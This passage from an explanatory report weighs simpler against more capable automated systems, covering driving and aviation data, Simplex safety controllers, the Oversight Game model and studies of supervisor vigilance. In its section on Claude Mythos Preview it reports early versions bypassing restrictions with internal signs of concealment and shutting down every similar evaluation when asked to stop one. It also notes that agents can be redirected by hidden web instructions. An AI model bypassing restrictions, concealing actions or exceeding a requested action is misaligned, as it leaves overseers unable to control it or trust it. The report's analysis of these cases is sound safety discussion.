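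NHTSA had also begun to investigate crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before a decision on a recall. By then the investigation covered 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. The article also describes dozens of videos, collected by NBC News, of people who seemed to be asleep in moving Teslas. A congressman complained to the government that owners could defeat the driver-monitoring camera by covering it with a folded banknote.

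None of this gives a crash rate. Owners of three million cars together drive an enormous distance, and some crashes would have happened without the system. The investigations were still open, and NHTSA had not decided whether Full Self-Driving was defective.

### Why nobody can compare them cleanly

The obvious test, comparing crashes per mile in driverless and supervised cars, isn't possible with American data. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the distance their cars travel, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS found 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to count, 64 in driverless cars and 25 in cars with a person supervising. It couldn't tell which group crashed more often per mile because it had no mileage for the supervised cars.

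Relying on data that companies volunteer may also make driverless cars in general look safer than they are. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, which lost its licence, but nobody outside the company could calculate a crash rate. Tesla now runs driverless taxis too, and in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing allegations that they broke speed limits in school zones (AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*). The evidence was thin, consisting of one complaint and a few social media posts, but it is a reason not to assume that other companies' cars perform as well as Waymo's.

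The cars also drive on different roads. Waymo chooses the areas where its cars operate and has done most of its driving on city streets. Owners of cars with driver assistance choose when to switch it on, and many use it mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds.

Reporting rules make even the comparison with ordinary drivers difficult. Until 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside entering a car park counted as having crashed, while people fail to report around half of their crashes. IIHS researchers therefore had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept 22% of the 736 crashes. A stricter or looser standard would have changed the result.

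When a supervised car crashes, investigators also have to establish whether the person or the software was driving. In *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, Campbell (2026) reports a crash in which the driver had taken over from the system. The software didn't cause such a crash in any simple sense, but a bad takeover is what we would expect if the middle-ground argument is right.

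Finally, a driverless car may still get help from people. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the service as having no human driver, in the vehicle or remotely. Waymo does have remote staff who answer questions from its cars, such as how to get past a blocked road, but the car still does the driving. Crash figures can't separate the staff's contribution from the software's. But their job is much easier than a backup driver's, because the car asks for help when it needs it and can usually wait for the answer.

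The crash data support the claim that a capable enough car can drive without a supervisor in places chosen for it. They don't show that supervised systems are worse than ordinary driving. The argument for that claim relies on Google's trial, the regulator's case files and laboratory experiments on attention.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airliners became more automated in stages, and pilots stayed on board throughout. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average of fatal accidents for each:

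| Generation | In service from | Main additions | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

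With fly-by-wire, the pilot's controls send commands to a computer, which adjusts the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. Flight envelope protection stops the computer from carrying out commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, such as raising the nose so far that the wings stop producing enough lift.

The first two figures are much older than the others, so part of the improvement must come from better training, regulation and air traffic control, as Airbus acknowledges. The last two cover the same decade, so comparing them is fairer, although newer aircraft may also belong to richer airlines with better maintenance. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. It left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators hadn't yet settled the cause. Including it would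 add less than 0.01 to the fourth generation's rate.

The technology's effect is clearer when accidents are separated by type. Terrain warnings are meant to stop crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the rate of fatal accidents of that kind fell by 87% between the second and third generations. Envelope protection is meant to prevent loss of control in flight, and the rate of fatal accidents from that cause fell by 91% between the third and fourth.

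Aviation therefore supports the first argument, that more capable machines make fewer errors, better than it supports removing the supervisor. The number of accidents fell from decade to decade even as flights rose from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. But a terrain warning only gives information to the pilots, who still fly the plane. Envelope protection limits what they can do, yet two trained people still sit at the controls.

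### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes full control from the pilot for a few seconds. It runs in the background on F-16 fighters and pulls the aircraft up when it predicts an imminent collision with the ground. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it.

The system can take over when a pilot is unable to supervise it. Tight turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain until they pass out, and a busy pilot may fixate on a target and stop noticing the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over.

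The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, while two other F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in the last two months of 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but a save is fairly easy to verify when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is harder to check because it is a prediction.

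Auto GCAS is a strong case for letting a machine act without approval when a person is too slow. It supports capable systems in general less strongly, because it has one narrow task and takes control only when a crash is seconds away. People who prefer simple systems could also cite it as a success.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330, a fourth-generation aircraft, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

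The aircraft could still fly normally, and the crew mainly had to keep it level until the speed readings returned, which took about a minute. Instead, one of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, though a warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute. They also found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

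The accident fits Hawley's description closely. The automation worked for hours, then disconnected at night, in confusing conditions, leaving the aircraft to people who had rarely practised what they now had to do. They lost its best protection at the same moment. A robotaxi with a failed sensor can usually stop at the side of the road, but an airliner over the ocean cannot, so its designers need something to take over when the computer fails.

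People draw opposite lessons from the crash. You could argue that pilots need more practice at flying by hand, or that aircraft should be able to estimate their speed from other sensors and keep their protections when the probes fail. Either would probably have helped. The crash doesn't show that the automation made flying more dangerous overall. Envelope protection seems to have prevented many more crashes than the handover problem caused, since Airbus's figure of a 91% lower rate for loss of control covers every year since 1958, including 2009.

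### Better-aligned models that carry more risk

For AI models, the argument is that a more capable model better understands what people want from it. A weak model may take an instruction too literally or miss an obvious exception. A stronger one should infer that someone who asks for a cure for cancer doesn't want it to kidnap people for experiments. It should therefore need fewer corrections.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026, provides some support. It was far more capable than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, especially at programming and computer security. Deceptive behaviour and the success rate of people trying to misuse the model also both fell by more than half in tests. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic calls it the company's best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, meaning that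 its behaviour comes closest to what the company intends.

Yet these results don't show that capability caused the improvement. Anthropic changed the training several times after seeing early versions misbehave, and it credits some of those changes with much of the progress. The next model, Mythos 5, scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's alignment tests, so alignment doesn't always improve from one release to the next.

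Misunderstanding may not have been the main problem either. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes bypassed restrictions to finish a task. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity during these actions regularly found signals associated with rule-breaking and concealment. If the researchers interpreted those signals correctly, the model had represented the action as forbidden, and a better grasp of the instructions would not have stopped it.

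The main objection comes from Anthropic, which believes that its best-aligned model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released. It compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and such guides can take them to more remote places.

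Anthropic gives three reasons why this applies to models. A more capable model can cause more harm when it acts badly. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user finds hard to follow. And because it works well with more freedom and more powerful tools, people have a natural incentive to watch it less closely. In the expression for harm that gets through, the first reason raises the harm per error, and the other two raise the share of errors that nobody catches. People will also give the model more tasks. Even if its error rate halves, total harm rises when the product of the other three terms more than doubles.

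In one incident, a researcher asked an early version of the model to shut down a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. A system that could only suggest the command would have given the researcher a chance to notice the mistake. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. Its 24 hours of testing before internal release had missed the most worrying behaviours, partly because they were rare and tended to appear in long sessions.

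In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating is the company's own judgement and is not quantified. It also covers only part of the harm in question, because it leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Still, Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to say that its best-behaved model is its riskiest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats this admission as one of the most important statements in the system card.

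Defenders of capable systems can answer that the experienced guide is still the safer choice for any given climb. The extra danger comes from the clients' decision to attempt harder climbs, and they could choose not to. Waymo has set a limit of this kind by choosing where its cars operate, and a passenger can't direct one outside that area.

Anthropic set one such boundary when it urged customers not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. Internally, it gave the model more access than earlier ones and checked on it less often. The company describes the model as reliable at a limited set of simpler tasks, and as highly capable but not fully reliable at work that would take a specialist hours or days, so users are still in Hawley's middle ground on those longer jobs.

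## The case that design can provide both capability and control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that a well-designed system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. The arguments for simpler systems and for more capable ones usually assume instead that people lose control as machines do more. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) criticises Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where every step up gives the computer more to do and the person less say. He replaces it with two separate scales, one for automation and one for human control.

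### Two scales instead of one

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for shaking hands. The screen shows the picture before the user takes it, and if the camera has focused on a bush, the user can tap on the person behind it. A lift passenger picks a floor, and the lift automatically controls the doors, the speed and the coordination with other lifts, but firefighters have a switch that overrides the automatic control.

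Shneiderman also describes four ways to give a patient pain relief after surgery:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine | A machine picks the dose from the time of day and body sensors, which can't measure how much pain the patient feels |
| **Much human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses prevents an overdose | The patient squeezes a trigger, the pump adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre |

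He doesn't want every machine to be high on both scales. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also thinks designers can go too far in either direction. Boeing gave its 737 MAX an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, left the system out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Too much human control is dangerous as well, which is why some cars test a driver's breath before they start.

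A person using a camera or a lift chooses the picture or the floor, and the machine handles the details, so more automation takes no control away from the person. This works only if the person can see whether the result is right and has enough time and an effective way to correct it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives high-speed trading as a case where people may not have enough time, because trading programs can destabilise a market before anyone reacts. Shneiderman replies that market managers with good records can often repair the damage, but that is oversight after the event rather than control.

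An agent that writes an economic report is a harder case because it is left to choose the dataset, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished report that it chose poorly. Shneiderman's examples prove that a machine can be high on both scales, but not that an AI agent can be, and he offers no objective way to measure either scale. He also leaves open how people will stay skilled and vigilant when they seldom have to act, though his control centre for hundreds of pumps would depend on their vigilance.

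### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, uses the same pain-relief pump as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Sha treats the patient as a component that nobody can verify, and limits on doses keep the pump safe whatever the patient does. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

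His example is sorting a list. Suppose you have a slow sorting program you have proved correct and a fast one you can't verify. You let the fast program rearrange the list, but block it from adding, deleting or altering items. Then you check that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, you use the slow program. The system always sorts correctly, even if you replace the fast program with a person.

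The *Simplex architecture* applies this to machines that move. It has three parts:

- The **performance controller** normally runs the machine. It can be as complex as its designers like, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The **safety controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify. It may perform badly, but it keeps the machine safe.
- The **decision module**, which engineers also verify, decides which controller is in charge.

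Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of the other.

The decision module must act before something goes wrong, because afterward the safety controller may be unable to help. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes two sets of states. A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit. It is *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. The set of recoverable states, called the *recoverable region*, is smaller than the set of admissible states because moving machines take time to stop.

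Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards the edge of a loading dock at 4 metres per second. Its safety controller only brakes, which slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second. From a speed of *v*, the robot needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the edge is at least that far away. At 4 metres per second, it needs 4 metres. If the edge is only 3 metres away, the robot hasn't yet broken a limit, but it will go over the edge even if it brakes immediately.

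Every half second, the performance controller proposes a command and the decision module works out where that command would leave the robot:

| Distance to the edge | Proposed command | Distance left after half a second | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | Speed up to 5 m/s | 4.75 m | 6.25 m | Refuse and brake |
| 7 m | Stay at 4 m/s | 5 m | 4 m | Allow |
| 5 m | Stay at 4 m/s | 3 m | 4 m | Refuse and brake |

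When the module rejects the last command, the safety controller starts braking 5 metres from the edge, and the robot stops 1 metre short of it. The module can return control once the robot is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

The decision module doesn't check whether a command is useful. It allows a pointless detour as long as the robot could still stop afterwards. So Simplex can guarantee that the robot stays on the dock, but not that it completes its deliveries.

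Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. A second controller, based on the one Boeing had used in the 747 for over 25 years, backs up its sophisticated normal flight software. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the second controller could handle. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, has a similar design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) classes Auto GCAS's fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as a safety controller and the pilot as the complex controller.

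The guarantee depends on how accurately the engineers know the machine. If water on the dock halves the robot's braking, the robot needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. It then goes over the edge even though every part of the software has worked as designed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha later acknowledged that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original design no longer works. Engineers could always assume the dock is wet, but then the robot would move slowly on dry days too.

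The backup also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if the operating system crashes and stops the safety controller or the decision module.

### Autonomy that depends on reliability and risk

A second approach is to require human approval only for the actions that matter most. Designers choose these actions based on how risky and sensitive they are and whether they can be undone. As the agent proves reliable, its supervisors relax some of these requirements so that it can do more on its own.

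Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, asks organisations to require approval when the stakes are high, when an action is irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, and when it reaches a boundary the user has set. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask for confirmation before an action with real-world consequences, to require the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service lets a developer choose whether the agent asks the user a yes-or-no question or hands back control so that the user can change the details before the agent continues.

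In the office, an agent could search for datasets without asking, collect its changes to a shared spreadsheet for one review at the end, and always wait for approval before emailing a client. After a few months of good work, the office might stop reviewing the spreadsheet but keep the rule about emails. Such approval rules might have prevented an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from shutting down every similar evaluation instead of one, if somebody had thought to list stopping other people's jobs as a risky action.

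Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call a stricter version of this *justified delegation*. They would expand what an agent may do only where there is evidence that people can trace its actions, limit its authority, detect failures, recover safely and keep suitable control. They offer this as a rule of thumb rather than a tested standard. In the research they reviewed, evidence that agents can take more kinds of action was more convincing than evidence that they finish jobs reliably or recover from mistakes. For example, an agent that can use a mouse and keyboard can operate almost any program, but its actions may be hard to verify, and a hidden instruction on a web page can redirect it.

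### The Oversight Game

Designers could let an agent and its supervisor learn when the person should step in, instead of writing the approval rules in advance. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a two-player game. They leave the original agent unchanged and add a layer around it. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same moment, the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

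| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent plays** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **The agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's setup, the person can intervene only if the agent asks. They ruled out overrides to find out what would give an agent a reason to defer when nobody can force it to.

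Their main theorem concerns an agent that stops asking at one particular step and goes ahead instead. If the change makes the agent better off, it doesn't make the person worse off. This holds under two conditions:

- The players must have a common score. Whenever one player changes strategy and the other doesn't, the player who changed must gain or lose exactly as much as the common score does. Game theorists call this a *Markov potential game*.
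- The person must get no separate benefit from being asked. Overman and Bayati call this the *ask-burden assumption*.

If the agent gains by not asking, the person can't be worse off. For the agent to gain, the common score must have risen. The person gets the common score plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy, and by the ask-burden assumption, that remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking.

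These conditions are strong and include most of what a worried supervisor would want to prove. The easiest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then the theorem shows only that whatever is good for one is good for the other. Overman and Bayati accept that the result is then straightforward. They treat the conditions as instructions for designers, who would write a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. But the designers then have to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation. The ask-burden assumption can also fail because being asked may help a supervisor stay in practice.

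The guarantee weakens quickly when the players' rewards differ. If each player's reward departs from the shared one by up to κ at each step, the person could lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the players give to the next step compared with the current one. With γ at 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. In one of Overman and Bayati's tests, the penalty is 0.1 for asking one question and 50 for stepping into lava. The bound is a worst case, though, and when they gave the two players different penalties, the pair still learned to avoid the lava completely.

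In that test, they trained a program to cross a simple grid and then put lava on its usual route. When the program asked and the simulated person oversaw, the person picked a safe move at random, without knowing where the goal was. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The players also learned not to intervene in safe areas, and their rate of intervention fell from around 50% to 28%. They learned partly by stepping into lava. Such mistakes are harmless in a simulation but would not be in an office.

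A more realistic test used 144 tasks in which an assistant works with tools such as email or payment services. In one task, a user asks the assistant to give some guests access to a smart lock, without specifying which guests or for how long. Two separately trained copies of a language model played the agent and the person supervising it. The agent learned to ask at the risky steps, and the simulated person learned to oversee them. But Overman and Bayati built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe result. The simulated person could choose not to look, but always caught the problem when it did. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

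### Interfaces and work rules for the supervisor

Real supervisors sometimes miss things even when they look. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at noticing. Two of the three had argued against fully autonomous agents a year earlier. In this paper, they accept that people will use agents and ask what supervisors need.

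Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, so some of the testing has to happen while it works. The user usually has to do this, but also wants the work finished. Plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than the user can read them, and the requests for approval wear the user down. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of skill decay to argue that users gradually lose the ability to judge the work as they do less of it themselves.

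Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agent. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired supervisor approves summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training may favour agents that write them, even if no developer intends this. Those summaries then weaken the next supervisor's checks further. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and their evidence is for its separate parts, such as a study in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them.

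Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine gives its user something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of the whole plan. They agree that better explanations would help, but people rarely read explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more.

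Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Supervisors write down their own decision before they see the agent's; the agent stops before a serious step and asks what assumption the approval rests on |
| Fewer, better decisions | The supervisor reviews related changes together; software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Managers track whether reviews get shorter as the work gets harder, and plant known errors to see who catches them |
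| Training | Supervisors regularly do the task without AI, and learn to tell fluent output from correct output |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Job design | The reviewer knows the subject, gains nothing from approving, and has no targets for volume |

Planted errors are especially useful because they show roughly what share of errors nobody catches, which is otherwise very hard to measure. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that 40% get through, though with so few errors the true figure could easily be 20% or 60%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job.

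Many of these remedies come from research on older kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. Nobody has tested the whole set on people who supervise agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for that research themselves.

### Tasks with no safe state

The loading-dock robot is easy to protect because two numbers describe its situation and stopping is always safe. Most work people give to AI agents isn't like this. No formula gives an agent's distance from a misleading conclusion. Stopping can also do harm, for example when an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system and the staff can't use either system.

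Designers can often create a safe state where none exists. For example, a company can copy its records and have the agent work on the copy. Zhu and Cai observe that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of every change, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that operates somebody's account through the screen. Sha's sorting example suggests checking only the property that matters most, which works well when checking is much easier than doing the work. A program can confirm that the figures in an economic report match the dataset, but not that the agent chose the right dataset.

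These replies recover part of what Simplex offers. Backups and automatic checks can limit many kinds of damage, but they don't prove that the agent will stay safe. They also can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so actions that can't be undone still need approval from someone who is paying attention.

### Records that don't carry over

An agent that has completed 300 tasks without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time on similar tasks, but that estimate doesn't extend to different ones. The program in Overman and Bayati's grid had an excellent record until they added lava. Zhu and Cai also warn against reading too much into success on benchmarks, where the tasks are relatively clean and testers can reset everything after a mistake. Consistency is also a problem, because an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in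 a row.

Supporters of graduated autonomy can answer that an agent should earn trust separately for each kind of task. In Zhu and Cai's account, a test result applies to the whole arrangement tested, including the model, the software around it, the setting and whoever delegates the work. A company that replaces the model or connects a new tool therefore needs new evidence. This advice is sound but slow to follow. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and the developer may release a new model before the company finishes testing.

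The agent's record also depends on how closely supervisors check its work. If they check less closely, they report fewer mistakes, and the agent seems more reliable. A company that follows the rule would then give the agent more freedom just when supervisors are catching fewer of its mistakes. Planted errors and later audits can show whether the agent has improved or its supervisors have stopped checking, so graduated autonomy needs some of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies to work.

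### Friction that people remove

Every pause takes time, and users often remove them when they can, as Lee did with Claude Code. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

One reply is that carefully reviewing only the requests that matter can take less time than approving every one. A hundred requests a day at 20 seconds each take more than half an hour. If only five of them matter, a supervisor could spend two minutes on each and finish in ten minutes. This works only if somebody picks the right five, because the supervisor never sees a dangerous action that has been classed as routine.

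Designers can also add friction that users can't remove. The pain-relief pump's lockout works because the patient can't switch it off, and an employer can likewise require breaks, rotation and a separate reviewer. But employers also gain from faster work, and may drop these rules to get it. Shneiderman proposes that independent bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers check how organisations design and run these systems, which would give employers a reason to keep rules that slow work down.

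## Whether supervision weakens as systems improve

Supporters of simpler systems and of more capable ones mostly agree that supervisors will catch a smaller share of mistakes as a system gets better. They disagree about whether the lower error rate makes up for this. That depends on how far the share falls and on what people do with the better system.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that better automation leaves people with a harder job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, and nobody asks whether a person can do them well.

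The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching doesn't have this picture, has no time to build one in an emergency, and may also be out of practice.

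Watching is no easier, because vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that it is "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults, and that automatic alarms have to do it. But then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators don't check equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control.

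The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. On this argument, if the company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no good way to tell which ones to accept.

Bainbridge's recommendations support both sides. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. This is close to the argument for simpler systems. But where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

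She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Bainbridge's paper explains why the supervisor of a very reliable system might miss most of its failures, but it doesn't measure how many are missed. It also doesn't show that the total number of missed failures rises as systems become more reliable, since a more reliable system fails less often.

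### Why people check a better system less

Suppose checking a task takes two minutes and always reveals any mistake. With an error rate of 5%, a supervisor spends an average of 40 minutes on checks for each mistake found. At 1% it takes 200 minutes, and at 0.1% more than 33 hours. It may be sensible to stop checking at that point if missing a mistake would do less harm than losing 33 hours of work. The decision is worse if a mistake could kill somebody, or if the supervisor saves the time and a client suffers the harm.

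Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model of a recruiter who sees an AI system's assessment of a job candidate. The recruiter can act on the assessment, or can investigate at a cost *C* and find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the assessment, lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, the recruiter investigates a candidate with a 60% chance of being good, but accepts one with a 95% chance without investigating, and is wrong about one such candidate in 20.

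The recruiter always investigates if the AI is useless and never investigates if it is perfect, and makes no mistakes in either case. Between these extremes, the recruiter accepts some wrong assessments, so the accuracy of the pair falls before it rises as the AI improves. This assumes that people who investigate are always right. Dell'Acqua notes that if investigators sometimes made mistakes, accuracy would still dip, but it would end up higher than it began.

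The recruiter in this model is alert and careful, and knows exactly how good the AI is. Real supervisors have to learn this from experience, which can mislead them. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks in a row without a mistake, compared with 0.6% for a system with a 5% error rate. Supervisors of the better system will therefore often see a long run of perfect work, and may start to trust the system too much.

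A passive supervisor also loses situation awareness, because someone watching a machine make a decision doesn't have to find out what is going on first, as they would if they were making it themselves.

### Handing over the choice of action

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control and air traffic control. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given part of the work, or if it went beyond analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. This ranges from +1, if more automation always went with a higher ranking on the measure, to −1, if it always went with a lower one.

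| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved results when everything worked, but made them worse when people had to take over. The evidence on situation awareness was less consistent. More automation reduced it in five experiments, had no effect in four and improved it in two.

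The trade-off was much stronger when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues think choosing an action helps people keep track of the situation. But they made this comparison after seeing the results, and not all six experiments tested a breakdown.

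*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result for pilots. When the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots with full automation. They also tracked more accurately than pilots who did everything by hand.

These results support proposals such as Karnofsky's tool AI, which analyses the options and leaves the choice to a person, but they aren't evidence that the tool should be less intelligent. They also don't identify a safe middle level of automation, because Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation helped people without making them perform worse when it failed. If a system fails for one hour in 10,000, a large loss of performance during that hour may matter less than a small improvement in all the others,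 unless that hour can cause a disaster.

Most of the participants were students, and none had practised handling an automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing the 18 studies reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people perform in a complex workplace. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should base design principles on what they observe in complex systems. Studies are also inconsistent on whether partial automation changes drivers' mental workload (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

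A more basic problem with using these experiments to predict what happens when a system improves is that they varied the machine's autonomy rather than how often it was right. The machine also failed completely when it broke down, so the experiments tested how well people took over more directly than whether they would notice a subtle mistake.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's experiment varied the AI's accuracy directly. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates for a software engineering job based on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter received either no advice or advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their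 AI was, practised on the first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, but the evidence for this depends on the measure:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score that also counts confidence, out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
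| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |

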